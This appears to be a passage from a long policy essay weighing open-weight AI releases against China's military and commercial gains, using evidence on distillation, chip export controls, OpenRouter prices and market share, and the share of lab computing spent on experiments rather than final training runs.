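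Later evidence supports the point about substitutes. McFaul and Bresnick, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, analyzed thousands of PLA procurement documents from the past three years. They found military units asking for systems built on DeepSeek and Alibaba models, for tasks ranging from translation to cyberattack and the control of groups of unmanned vehicles. If Meta had never released Llama, those units would still have plenty of models to choose from. But American releases still contribute. The laboratory that wanted sixteen H100s planned to use them with "DeepSeek-70B", which is probably the model DeepSeek made by fine-tuning a later version of Llama.

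Keeping a model closed does not fully deny its abilities to the PLA. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026) reports on a review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, which found that military researchers had trained systems on outputs from OpenAI and Anthropic models. *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026) describes one paper in which members of a PLA unit used GPT-3.5 to train smaller models that summarized computer code almost as well. An open release should therefore be compared with a closed model that leaks some of its abilities.

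Representative Michael McCaul introduced the proposed legal remedy, the ENFORCE Act, in May 2024. LegiScan's *ENFORCE Act* (2024) records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 43 to 3 two weeks later, but it went no further. The bill would have amended the main export-control law to cover AI systems important to national security. The Foundation for American Innovation, which supported the bill, stressed that it would impose no restrictions itself and would only confirm that the Commerce Department could control the export of these systems' weights.

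For an open model, that authority would amount to a power to stop publication, because weights on a public website are available in every country, while a chip can be withheld from China and still sold in Canada. The ACLU (2024) and other groups warned the committee that the department could effectively ban the online publication of AI systems. McCaul said in a statement published by the House Foreign Affairs Committee that regulators could control closed systems under the bill "without stifling U.S. innovation or affecting open-source models". That is hard to reconcile with his response to ChatBIT, when he called the bill necessary to keep American AI out of China's hands.

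Those who played down ChatBIT had the stronger argument, since the PLA gained little from a model so far behind. But that argument applies only to old or mediocre models, so a lab could not use it to defend releasing its best current model.

### Amodei's case for controlling chips and distillation

In July 2026, during the dispute over Kimi K3, some people accused Anthropic of wanting to ban open-weight models. Dario Amodei replied in a statement on Anthropic's website that the company had never advocated a ban and that open models without dangerous capabilities are a public good.

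Amodei mainly fears that an authoritarian government, most plausibly China's, will build more powerful AI than the United States has and use it to gain permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. He thinks this danger doesn't depend on whether the government's models are open. The most dangerous model might be a secret one that goes only to the PLA and the Ministry of State Security, and forbidding American businesses to use Kimi would do nothing to prevent that.

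Amodei instead wants to end sales to China of advanced chips and the equipment to make them, and to act against smuggling. China makes few such chips, and the most powerful models need a great many, so Amodei thinks China cannot overtake the United States without American hardware. Amodei also wants a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, because learning from a stronger model takes much less computing than training from scratch. In Amodei's view, distillation can bring Chinese labs to within a few months of American ones, but not level with them. Amodei proposes mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, to address the secondary concern of misuse by criminals or terrorists.

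This is a convincing reason not to worry much about whether Chinese models are open, but it does not show that opening American models is harmless. Amodei's premises suggest it would do harm. If answers collected through fraudulent accounts are valuable enough to justify a crackdown, the complete weights of the same model would be far more valuable. Releasing them would also weaken the chip controls, since a Chinese lab could start from a finished model and save its scarce chips for other work. Just Security cites a Federal Reserve estimate that the United States has about 74% of the world's high-end AI computing capacity and China 14%. Publishing a frontier model would give Chinese developers the results of training runs that few of them have the computing capacity to do themselves.

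Some recent evidence suggests that both of Amodei's preferred controls slow Chinese labs down. Since November 19, Chinese companies have needed American licenses to use large numbers of advanced US chips in overseas data centers. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. Zhipu missed its November target for GLM-5.5, partly because American safeguards against distillation had become more effective. These accounts come from anonymous sources, and only one of them gave the explanation for Zhipu's delay. Zhipu partly worked around the problem by releasing GLM-5.4, an improved version of a smaller model.

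### How much of China's progress comes from distillation

In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory that named six Chinese developers and described distillation as the core of their strategy. A US official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason China had narrowed the gap with the US. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations told Reuters that it was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). Moonshot has denied distilling Anthropic's Fable to make Kimi K3.

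The most detailed public figures come from Anthropic, which said in February that three Chinese labs had obtained more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within a day.

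Nathan Lambert analyzed these numbers in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* and concluded that DeepSeek's share was too small to matter. Lambert estimated 150 to 400 billion tokens for the other two labs combined, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. The fine-tuning dataset for Olmo 3, which Lambert helped build, had about 20 billion tokens. Lambert accepts that that much data could meaningfully improve a model but doubts that it was crucial.

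One reason for doubt is the growing role of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. The student model has to make these attempts itself, and generating them uses most of the computing. Lambert and Brand accept that Chinese labs use answers from closed models in the earlier stage, when a model learns by imitation. A closed model could also grade the student's attempts during reinforcement learning, but a large run may involve tens of millions of attempts, and having Claude or GPT grade each one would be slow and extremely expensive.

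Imitating a model is less straightforward than it sounds. Lambert and Brand say that researchers who compare teacher models repeatedly find that the strongest is not necessarily the best teacher. The leading public dataset of worked reasoning still comes from QwQ-32B, an old Qwen model. If training on a model's outputs were enough to match it, anyone could have caught up with Kimi K3 or GLM, whose outputs are much easier to obtain than Claude's.

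Lambert and Brand have other explanations for the Chinese labs' progress. The labs have small, focused research teams, fewer customers competing for their computers and, recently, more data from outside suppliers. They also have more chips, through smuggling, rented data centers in countries such as Malaysia, and Huawei's growing production. The increase in chips partly supports Amodei, who wants the government to act on smuggling and overseas data centers. Huawei's chips fit his argument less well. Brand thinks it very likely that Meituan trained a recent model entirely on Chinese chips, as the company claims.

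Cheung, who reviewed Chinese research papers, calls distillation important but "not decisive", which seems the most reasonable reading. Amodei thinks it brings China within a few months of the frontier, while Lambert thinks it gains a lab a few months in a particular field, so they disagree less than the public argument suggests. To measure the effect properly, a lab would have to train the same model with and without outputs from American models. Brand doubts that anyone will publish such a comparison, because the lab would have to reveal how it got the outputs.

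Lambert's doubts apply less to open weights. A lab could download a teacher model and run it on its own machines to grade a student model's attempts. It would pay no fees and could see all the teacher's reasoning, though a very large teacher would occupy many chips. American companies already learn from open models. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* says, for example, that Nvidia's latest Nemotron models are in large part distilled from Chinese ones. So even if distillation from closed models explains little of China's progress so far, an open American frontier model could help Chinese labs a good deal.

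The same article reports the investor Kevin Xu's argument against cutting the labs off, which is that labs relying on distillation may never learn the techniques they would need to take the lead. A successful crackdown could therefore make them stronger competitors in the long run. This is possible, but so far there is no evidence for that long-term benefit to China, while there is some for the short-term delay.

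### Whether American controls push China toward open models

Chip controls may also have encouraged the openness that American policymakers now worry about. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, looked for this effect on GitHub, the main website for sharing code. They counted forks, which are developers' own copies of a project, in the weeks around four American policy events: the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 and the export controls of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024. They compared activity they associated with China and with the United States, both for language-model projects and for others.

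After the events, forks of language-model projects rose by an average of 0.143 per project per week in the Chinese group, or about one extra fork a week for every seven projects. In the American group, they rose by 0.012. The difference was largest around controls that directly limited access to computing. Jin and colleagues also found that after the 2022 controls, Chinese researchers shifted toward methods that save computing, relative to American researchers.

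The comparison with other projects helps because it removes changes that affected all of GitHub in one country. The method is weakest in how it identifies the country. Jin and colleagues had no locations for these forks, so they assigned any fork made up to hour 17 to China and any later one to the United States. GitHub records events in Coordinated Universal Time. If the study used the same clock, the Chinese group covers 18 hours, including the whole European working day and the morning on the American East Coast. A worldwide rise in interest, spread evenly over the day, would then produce three times as many extra forks in the Chinese group as in the American one. The study found about twelve times as many, so the long window can't explain the whole result, but many of the "Chinese" forks probably came from elsewhere.

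The timing of the controls also makes the rise harder to interpret. The October 2022 controls came at the end of China's week-long National Day holiday, so part of the rise may only have been people returning to work. DeepSeek published its V3 model less than four weeks after the December 2024 controls, and that release could have drawn developers to language-model projects for reasons unrelated to chips. With only four events, one such coincidence can make a large difference.

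Jin and colleagues claim only an association. Their results are consistent with restrictions making Chinese developers more interested in software they can run and modify themselves, but can't establish that the controls caused China's turn to open models. A fork also doesn't show that anyone used the code or built a better model with it.

They also found that Chinese developers extensively forked American open models, such as Llama 3. Interest seemed to grow for longer and reach a higher total in China than in the United States, but this comparison uses the same division of the day, which would favor China even if interest were equal. If the pattern is real, Chinese developers make good use of what American labs publish.

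### When release would help the United States more than China

A release is a net gain against China only if the influence China loses abroad outweighs the capability that Chinese labs and the PLA acquire. That is most likely when Chinese developers already have something at least as good, as they did when Amazon released Ergo. By contrast, publishing the weights of Claude Fable 5.2 in December could have given Chinese labs about three months of progress at once, and more in the fields where open models lag furthest. Even a model that scores lower overall than China's own could help Chinese labs if it were better for training other models in one field or came with an unfamiliar training recipe.

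The American model must also take users away from Chinese models, and the two requirements conflict. A large American model probably has to outperform Kimi at something to win many of its users. But any capability that wins them over is also new to Moonshot, Kimi's developer, which can download the model the same day.

An American lab can partly avoid the conflict by competing on qualities that matter more to users than to Chinese developers. A ministry that fears a hidden backdoor in Chinese models would benefit from an American model no better than Moonshot's Kimi, but Moonshot would learn little from it. Users would also benefit from a good small model for laptops, or one with thorough documentation and support for languages that Chinese labs have neglected, and those labs would again learn little.

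If chip controls work, the geopolitical case for releasing frontier models becomes weaker. If the controls mean Moonshot's next major model takes a year instead of six months, Chinese models would fall further behind and foreign users would have less reason to choose them. American frontier weights would also become more valuable to Chinese labs, which would otherwise have to wait longer for comparable models of their own.

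## How open weights spread capability

The public-benefit case for open weights is that competition between hosts lowers prices, and that users can run the model privately, adapt it, keep access to it permanently and study its internals. There is plenty of evidence about prices, but the evidence for the other benefits is mostly examples, even though a cheap closed service would be least able to match those benefits.

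### Competition among hosts

Anyone with enough chips can sell access to an open-weight model, so hosts have to compete on price. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, found 16 companies selling access to DeepSeek-V3 through OpenRouter, while only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft sold GPT-5. Extra sellers don't lower the price if the developer sets it. Five services offered Claude Sonnet 4, for example, all at the same price.

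Open-weight models also change price much more often than closed ones. *OpenRouter price changes* (overfeed.news, 2026) covers 421 paid models, tracked daily from August 22 to November 19. Open-weight models accounted for 97% of the 732 price changes. Almost half of them changed price at least once, compared with 6% of closed models. Four in ten changes returned a model to an earlier price.

Competition probably explains only part of why open models are cheap. Nagle and Yue found a fairly weak correlation (−0.23) between the number of companies hosting an open model and its price. Some open models may also cost less to run, but this is hard to check because closed labs don't publish their running costs. In addition, a host pays nothing toward training the model, while the owner of a closed model has to recover that expense from customers.

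### How much users could save

Nagle, of MIT and the Linux Foundation, and Yue, of Georgia Tech, collected daily prices and token counts for models on OpenRouter from May to September 2025 and matched the models to their scores on well-known tests. OpenRouter handled slightly under 1% of the market they were studying, paid API access to language models. Their data exclude chatbot subscriptions and models people ran on their own machines.

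Weighted by use, open models averaged 89.6% of closed models' performance on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions. The figure was 83.3% on the programming test LiveCodeBench and 93.0% on MMLU Pro, which covers 14 academic and professional fields. Such percentages can understate a difference in quality. If a closed model answers 85% of the questions correctly, an open model with 89.6% of that score answers about 76% correctly, and so makes nearly 60% more mistakes.

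Nagle and Yue also measured how long open models took to match each week's best closed model on GPQA. The average fell from 27 weeks in the first half of 2024 to 17 in the second half and 13 in the first half of 2025. Open models may not have kept closing the gap since then. Epoch AI reports an average lag of four months, or about 17 weeks, for 2026, though on a different measure.

In the summer of 2025, closed models cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens and open ones $0.23, again weighted by use. A billion tokens would therefore cost $1,860 with closed models and $230 with open ones. These are prices for input, the text a model reads, and services usually charge more for the text it writes. Eastwood, in *AI open models have benefits. So why aren’t they more widely used?*, an article for MIT Sloan, says at one point that closed models cost 87% more. The figures actually mean that open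 models cost about 87% less, and that closed ones cost about eight times as much. (Over the whole five months, Nagle and Yue put the ratio at about six.)

Even so, closed models processed about 80% of the tokens and took about 96% of the revenue. Some customers seemed to be overpaying. A large Qwen3 model scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on science and programming and cost $0.18 per million tokens, compared with $2.00 for GPT-4.1, yet people used GPT-4.1 far more.

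To estimate the possible savings, Nagle and Yue searched each week from June to August for cases where an open model scored higher than a closed one and cost less. They then calculated how spending would change if all the closed model's users switched, using four tests and three ways of choosing the replacement. The median result was a 70.6% reduction in spending on OpenRouter. Applied to an estimated worldwide market of $35.1 billion in 2025, that comes to $24.8 billion a year.

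This estimate is generous. It assumes that OpenRouter's customers are typical and that a test score captures everything they want from a model. Nagle told Eastwood that it also leaves out the cost of switching, which can be high for a company that has built its software around the behavior of one model. Nagle and Yue acknowledge that some customers could have saved money by moving to a newer, cheaper closed model, so only part of the estimated $24.8 billion in savings would come from open weights.

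### Prices and use since 2025

Many users have since switched to open models. In *Tokens Aren't Fungible*, whoisnnamdi noted that open models' share of tokens on OpenRouter had stayed near 30% for so long that the company called it an equilibrium. The share then rose from 31% in the first week of December 2025 to 78% in the week of November 23, 2026, according to OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026). It has also risen on a similar service run by Vercel, where open-weight models processed 56% of tokens in August, according to Kitson's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (2026).

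The average price OpenRouter's paying customers paid fell by 84% between early January and late November, from $0.88 to $0.14 per million tokens. 凤凰网科技's *OpenRouter年度报告* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, says OpenRouter attributes 28% of the fall to the move to cheaper open-weight models, 33% to caching, and 16% to customers sending more input relative to output. Caching means that a service stores text it has already processed and charges less when the customer sends it again, which closed services can also do.

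Token counts exaggerate how many people have moved to open models, because much of the traffic now comes from agents. These programs call a model many times to complete one task and often send it the same instructions and files at each step. In November, agents accounted for 79% of OpenRouter's tokens but only 21% of requests.

Customers also kept buying closed models, which still account for nearly three-quarters of spending on OpenRouter. Total spending there grew 8.4-fold from January to November, so spending on closed models must have grown at least about sixfold. Customers seem to have used open models largely for additional work.

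A token from a closed model costs very roughly ten times as much as one from an open model, judging by their shares of tokens and spending on OpenRouter. *Open models cost a fifth of closed ones* (The Stochastic Parrot, 2026), an automated analysis of 358 models, finds that closed models' list prices are 5.6 times those of open models, with no measurable change in the ratio since 2023.

Businesses that process a lot of text gain the most from low prices. Uber said it had used up its 2026 AI budget in four months, according to Fortune (2026). Fortune also quoted Amazon's technology chief, Werner Vogels, on customers' shift toward cheaper open models, which Amazon sells access to. Frank's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* gives the example of Lindy, an AI assistant whose makers replaced Claude Sonnet with DeepSeek V4 Flash to cut costs.

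Further price cuts may increase use less than earlier ones did. EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026) gives a price elasticity of 5.5 for the second quarter, meaning use grew by about 5.5% for every 1% fall in price. By the fourth quarter it had fallen to 1.2. Better models also increased demand during the year, so neither number isolates the effect of price.

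### Control over data and the model

A company that rents an open model from a host pays less but still sends its data to someone else. To keep the data in-house, it has to run the model itself. Nagle told Eastwood that some companies believe instead that using an open model would expose their private data. Hospitals, law firms and government departments that handle confidential records are among the most likely to benefit from running their own models.

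Some businesses will pay extra to keep their AI data in house. Gupta reports in *Amazon's Ergo puts a price on keeping AI data in house* that they are accepting weaker performance than the best closed models offer and the higher cost of running Ergo themselves. Nobody has a good count of how many do so, because a model on a private machine sends no traffic through OpenRouter. Nagle and Yue point out that many organizations with security concerns deal directly with the owner of a closed model. A contract may give them enough protection, but it would not help a ministry whose computers have no connection to the internet.

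Running the weights also lets a company adapt the model more freely. It can fine-tune an open model on its own records and keep the result, whereas an adapted version of a closed model normally stays on the owner's servers. In *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects AI, 2026), Lambert predicts that open models will take a growing share of repetitive automation work, which will attract investment in efficient models for particular fields. Frank goes further, saying that startups are using open models to build specialized systems that greatly outperform ChatGPT and Claude Code, but his examples are about lower costs.

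Open weights could also benefit speakers of less common languages, whom commercial developers may have little reason to serve well. Singapore, for example, used Qwen3 for its national language model. *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) covers early-2026 releases including Cohere's multilingual Tiny Aya and two models from the Indian company Sarvam. These examples show that developers are interested, but not whether the models serve speakers better than a good closed model would.

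The same freedom to modify a model is available to people who want to misuse it.

Users who have a model's weights don't have to worry that its owner will withdraw it. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and customers could not use them again until July 1. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) argues that a government that holds the weights of its models can't lose them because of a supplier's policies or finances. Grogan also thinks that open models have removed the advantage of companies that train frontier models, but this is hard to reconcile with the growth in spending on closed models since then.

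### Research on how models work

When researchers send a question to a closed model, they get back text. With the weights, they can record the numbers the model computes while answering, change some of them and see how the answer changes. They can also retrain the model on different data and compare the two versions. *The Distillation Game*, for instance, needed this kind of access to its Llama student.

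Open weights also let researchers know exactly which model they are testing. In 2026 several independent testers could not fully evaluate Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, because the service refused some of their prompts or passed them to the weaker Opus 4.8. Another team can repeat a test of a downloaded model years later.

CSET, the Georgetown center where McFaul and Bresnick work, described the benefits and limits of this access in a blog post published during the Biden administration. Open weights let universities and small companies do research on large models they could never afford to train, though many still lack the computing power to experiment on them at scale. Researchers also can't use weights alone to test how changes to the original training would have affected the model. For that purpose, a small model published with its data and code, such as Olmo 3, can be more useful than a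 frontier model published without them.

A closed lab could give selected researchers access to a model's internals, which would serve some of the same purposes. But the lab would then decide who may study its product, and could turn away its critics.

### Hardware for the largest models

Few people can run the strongest open models themselves. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, as Tunguz notes. Even compressed to half a byte each, they take up 1,400 gigabytes, more than the combined memory of the sixteen H100 chips the PLA laboratory wanted. A laptop with 32 gigabytes could hold about 2% of the model.

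Ergo is smaller, with 1.1 trillion weights, but it still needs about 550 gigabytes at half a byte per weight. Amazon optimized Ergo for its own chips, and Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026) quotes TechCrunch's doubts about how easily other companies will be able to run it at first.

A company with enough memory to run an open model may still find it cheaper to pay a host. Suppose a suitable server costs $20,000 a month, including electricity and staff. At Nagle and Yue's average price for open models, that $20,000 would buy about 87 billion tokens from a host. Running the server would save money only if the company needed more tokens than that each month and the server could process them. At the average price for closed models, the company would break even at about 11 billion tokens a month. A host can keep its chips busy with requests from many customers,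 while a single company's server may sit idle at night.

Most individuals and small organizations can either rent a large open model or run a small one themselves. Someone with a laptop may gain more from a better small model than from another open model with a trillion weights.

### Ergo and the price of quality

With Amazon's Ergo, customers can trade quality for lower cost. *Amazon is entering the AI price wars* (Fried, 2026) presents it as part of a race to sell businesses much cheaper AI. Amazon (2026) tested Ergo on public benchmarks and on private tasks from its own businesses, which it kept out of the training data.

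| Test | Ergo | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSWE, a public coding test | 74.2 | 77.9 | 71.3 |
| AI SWE, Amazon's private coding tasks | 65.4 | 58.6 | 85.3 |
| Ultra Long Horizon, Amazon's very long private tasks | 20.5 | 13.1 | 60.1 |
| Code Quality, Amazon's private grading of code | 32.1 | 28.1 | 49.6 |

On the public test, both open models beat Opus 5.5, which is closed. On Amazon's private coding tasks, Ergo passed 65% and Opus 85%, and the gap was much larger on very long tasks. Amazon had an incentive to make Ergo look good, so its finding that a competitor's closed model did better is fairly credible. The results support Lambert's view, in Interconnects AI's *What comes next with open models*, that public benchmarks miss many of the closed models' biggest improvements.

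The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) reports that Ergo costs a tenth as much as Opus 5.5. This is easy to confuse with Amazon's comparison with Kimi K3.1 Pro, in which Ergo costs about 10% less ($1.41 per task instead of $1.58). If the first figure is right, Opus costs about $14 per task.

Whether Ergo is then the better choice depends on how easily a customer can detect its failures. Suppose a company tries every coding task with Ergo and sends only the failures to Opus. It would pay $1.41 for every task plus $14.10 for each of the 35% that Ergo fails, or about $6.30 per task on average. If the company's checks are reliable, it should complete at least as many tasks as with Opus alone for less than half the cost. On the very long tasks, Ergo would fail four times out of five, so at the same relative prices the company would save only about 10%.

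Ergo fails about 20 more tasks in every hundred than Opus, and without a reliable check, those extra failures can easily cost more than Ergo saves. By the same figures, Opus becomes cheaper once each failure costs the company more than about $64, which could be less than an hour of an engineer's time. Lambert wrote in Interconnects AI that many people, including Lambert, still pay for the most intelligent model. Costs fall dramatically once an open model can do a particular task, while the best closed models move on to more valuable ones.

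### How much cheap hosted access would achieve

Nagle and Yue also estimated how much more users would have spent if open models did not exist, assuming that each user of an open model would switch to the cheapest closed model that performed at least as well. Total spending on OpenRouter would have risen by only 1.0% to 3.5%, equivalent to $350 million to $1.23 billion a year across the whole market. The increase is small partly because few people used open models, which had only about 4% of revenue, and partly because companies such as Google already sold small closed models very cheaply. People who did use open models would have paid roughly 25% to 84% more.

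The benefit of open models was probably larger than this estimate. The calculation assumes that closed models would have cost the same without open competitors, although Nagle and Yue think competition probably holds their prices down. It also excludes the value of fine-tuning and any savings for developers of new models.

Open models now have a much larger share of the market. If they account for about a quarter of spending on OpenRouter and their users would face the same percentage increases, losing them would raise total spending by about 6% to 22%. This update is rough because closed models have also become cheaper for a given level of performance. In July, Latent Space (2026) quoted a claim that OpenAI's closed GPT-5.6 Luna outperformed Claude Opus 4.8 at about a quarter of the estimated cost. Its successor, GPT-6 Luna, processed more tokens than Kimi K3.1 Pro in the week to December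 7, according to OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings*.

A student or small business that only wants a capable model at a low price could get much of the benefit of open weights from a closed service, provided that several companies compete to offer one. However, a closed service can't run on a hospital's isolated network, and its owner can change or withdraw it. Open weights matter to users who can't accept these limits, but there are no good estimates of how many such users there are or how much they gain.

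The benefit of one more American release also depends on the open models people already have. 凤凰网科技 reports that seven of the ten most-used developers of open-weight models on OpenRouter are Chinese, and that together they supply 83% of the open-weight tokens there. Their models are already cheap, and customers can download the weights. A customer willing to use Kimi K3.1 Pro would save about 10% on Amazon's coding tasks by choosing Ergo instead, finish them in about a third less time and pass somewhat more of them. A bank that won't use Chinese models gains more, because the next-best American open model in Amazon's comparison, Inkling 2 Small from Thinking Machines, passed 51% of those tasks, against Ergo's 65%.

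## When open release reduces duplicated work

Published weights save users the cost of training a model, but they help much less if a developer plans to train its own, because most of a developer's computing goes to experiments. To spare rivals those experiments, a lab has to publish its training recipe, which few labs do in full.

### What a rival developer learns from weights

Singapore's national AI program built on Qwen3 and so avoided paying for a base model of its own. Most users save much less than the cost of a training run, because they would never have trained a model. A law firm, for example, would otherwise have rented a closed service or used no model at all.

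A startup that wants to train a better model than Amazon's Ergo can download Ergo and study its architecture, but still has to work out its own training recipe. Two labs can make very different training choices and end up with models of similar quality, so even an expert can't work backward from the weights to the recipe. Ai2, the nonprofit behind Olmo, adds that many useful changes to a model have to be made deep in the training process, which isn't possible with only the finished model.

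A published description of a model can save other developers experiments even when the weights stay private. OpenAI described GPT-3's architecture and training settings in a 2020 paper but did not release the model. The volunteer research group EleutherAI later based the settings for GPT-NeoX-20B on that description, because searching for the best ones at that size was impractical.

Distillation is the main way that weights alone can save a developer work. DeepSeek used its R1 model to train several smaller Qwen models, and *Keeping up with the GPTs* (Epoch AI, 2026) compares the results. On the mathematics test MATH, a student with 32 billion weights scored 94.3%, close to R1's 97.3%. On the science test GPQA, it scored 62.1% against R1's 71.5%, and the smallest student scored 33.8%. Epoch AI guesses that distillation can cut the computing a lab needs several-fold across a broad range of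 tasks, though it calls the evidence patchy. Distillation saves this work only when a lab is catching up with an existing model, because there is no teacher model for tasks that no model can do yet.

### How much of the cost goes to experiments

The most detailed measurements come from Ai2. In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) added up the computing used for Olmo 3, a family of models with 7 billion and 32 billion weights. Training and development took 8.34 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, of which 1.49 million went to the final training runs. The other 82.2% went to searches for good settings, comparisons of data mixtures, failed runs and other development work.

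Development took the smallest share in pretraining, the long first stage on general text, because the final run is so large, but that share was still 68.5%. In mid-training, when developers add a smaller set of carefully chosen data, it was 97.5%, or about 39 hours of experiments for every hour of the final run. In an earlier study that focused on pretraining, Morrison and other researchers had put development at about half of the total. They attribute the increase to the added stages, each of which needs its own experiments.

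Developers' published costs usually leave most of this out. The technical report *Olmo 3* (2025) estimates that the larger model cost about $2.75 million, based on running 1,024 chips for 56 days at $2 per chip-hour. At the same price, the 8.34 million chip-hours used for the whole model family would cost $16.7 million. Ai2 also used 4.9 million hours on a different kind of chip to generate training data.

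Much larger companies seem to divide their computing similarly. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, with 9.6% going to the final training runs of released models. For two Chinese companies, they took total spending from the companies' IPO documents and estimated the cost of the final runs from what is known about each model.

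| Developer | R&D computing | Share for final runs | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% | Denain and Wu |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% | Denain and Wu |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | $216 million | 12.3% | Denain and Wu |
| Ai2 (Olmo 3) | 8.34 million chip-hours | 17.8% | Morrison and colleagues |

The company estimates are rough. For example, one MiniMax video model accounts for about 40% of the company's estimated spending on final training runs, and its training could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Still, all four cases are consistent with the common claim that about 80% of the computing behind a leading model goes to work other than the final run.

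That 80% is an upper limit on what a published recipe could save other labs, and the real saving must be well below it. The company totals include basic research, synthetic data and unreleased models. Some experiments also apply only to the model being developed. *Olmo 3* explains that there is still little theory behind the later training stages, so Ai2 has to run many trials to find the right settings for a given base model. A lab with a different base model would have to repeat at least some of them. A published dataset, by contrast, can spare another lab the entire cost of generating it.

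The speech model Moshi provides some evidence that established recipes save work. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026) breaks down Moshi's computing by component and training stage, and finds that final runs took between 0.9% and 15.5% of the total. The share was much higher for the language model, Moshi's most standard component, than for others. Moshi's developers presumably needed fewer experiments for the language model because other researchers had already published so much about how to train them.

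### How Chinese labs learn from each other

Lambert (2026), in *How open model ecosystems compound*, argues that openness has given Chinese labs a cost advantage. Their technical reports are very thorough, so when one lab reports that an idea worked, others can adopt it with fewer trials of their own. For example, DeepSeek published GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that many other labs then used. Lambert thinks these savings could let the Chinese labs keep building for longer than outsiders expect. Ai2 points out that much of a closed lab's computing goes to experiments and intermediate results that never leave the organization.

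Lambert doesn't estimate how much money the Chinese labs save. Part of the evidence comes from visits to Moonshot, Zhipu, Meituan, Xiaomi and other developers in the spring of 2026. In Interconnects' *Notes from inside China's AI labs*, Lambert describes researchers who spoke of their competitors only with respect. A reader who claimed to work at one of the labs replied that tribalism between the labs is real and that people may not have wanted to show it to a visitor. Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs*, by someone else on the trip, warns that the people they met were trying hard to make a good impression. Lambert also heads a nonprofit that promotes open research, and so has a professional interest in it.

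Spending data don't settle whether learning from other labs reduces duplicated work. If it removes many experiments, labs behind the frontier should be able to devote a larger share of their computing to final training runs. MiniMax fits that prediction, but Zhipu's share is close to OpenAI's, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few for a firm conclusion. Also, a lab that avoids ten experiments may spend the money on ten new ones, in which case it would learn more but its share for final runs would stay the same.

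Labs also learn a lot from competitors that publish little. Researchers change jobs, talk to each other and work out methods from public hints. Epoch AI notes that a small academic team nearly reproduced DeepMind's protein-folding system AlphaFold 2 within seven months, despite limited public information. After OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, several labs built their own within months, some with several times less computing power. A published recipe therefore saves rivals only the experiments they would still have had to run after learning what they could in these ways.

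Closed labs can read the published reports too, but Lambert expects them to benefit less because they are some months ahead and have probably already answered many of the same questions. Epoch AI is more doubtful that sharing favors labs with less computing power, since ideas and researchers move in both directions.

The sharing is also incomplete. Mozilla found gaps in data disclosure in open releases, and the Chinese releases have them too. Lambert complains that companies often improve an open-source training tool internally and let the public version fall behind. Most of the largest open models are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each word. In May, Lambert knew of no truly open recipe for large-scale reinforcement learning on such models.

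Ai2's *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (November 2026) covers part of the problem of training such models. An appendix lists the hardware and workloads behind the results, though Ai2 kept more complete records for some experiments than for others. Ai2 also notes there that a list of the machines isn't enough to identify the software that ran on them. Recording an experiment well enough for outsiders to repeat it takes extra work, even for an organization that wants to share.

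### Why they don't share one base model

Chinese labs learn a lot from each other, but they could in principle save far more by training a single base model together. When a reader raised this with Lambert, he answered that building the best model now depends on fitting hardware, data and software together while all three are changing. A lab with Huawei chips may need a different design from one with Nvidia chips. A shared model would also suit some labs' data and products better than others', and the labs would have to agree on these choices again every few months.

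The companies also want to control a technology they expect to depend on. The delivery company Meituan and the electronics maker Xiaomi both train their own general models, whereas similar American companies would probably buy a service. Lambert calls this a "technology ownership mentality". The companies publish a general version to get feedback from outside developers and can keep private the versions adapted to their own products. They consider their own model worth paying for even if a rival's free one is about as good.

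### A worked example

The size of each saving is easier to see with numbers. Suppose N labs each spend T on a final training run and R on the experiments before it, and that a share d of those experiments would be the same at every lab. If the labs share nothing, they spend N(T + R) in total. If they publish their recipes fully and promptly, only one lab has to run each common experiment, and the total becomes:

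NT + NR(1 − d) + Rd

The three terms are the final runs, the experiments specific to each lab, and the experiments common to all the labs. With five labs, T = 20, R = 80 and d = 0.5, the total falls from 500 to 340.

| What the labs do | Final runs | Experiments | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share nothing | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| Publish weights, but all train their own models | 100 | 400 | 500 |
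| Publish recipes and all train their own models | 100 | 240 | 340 |
| Train one joint model | 20 | 80 | 100 |

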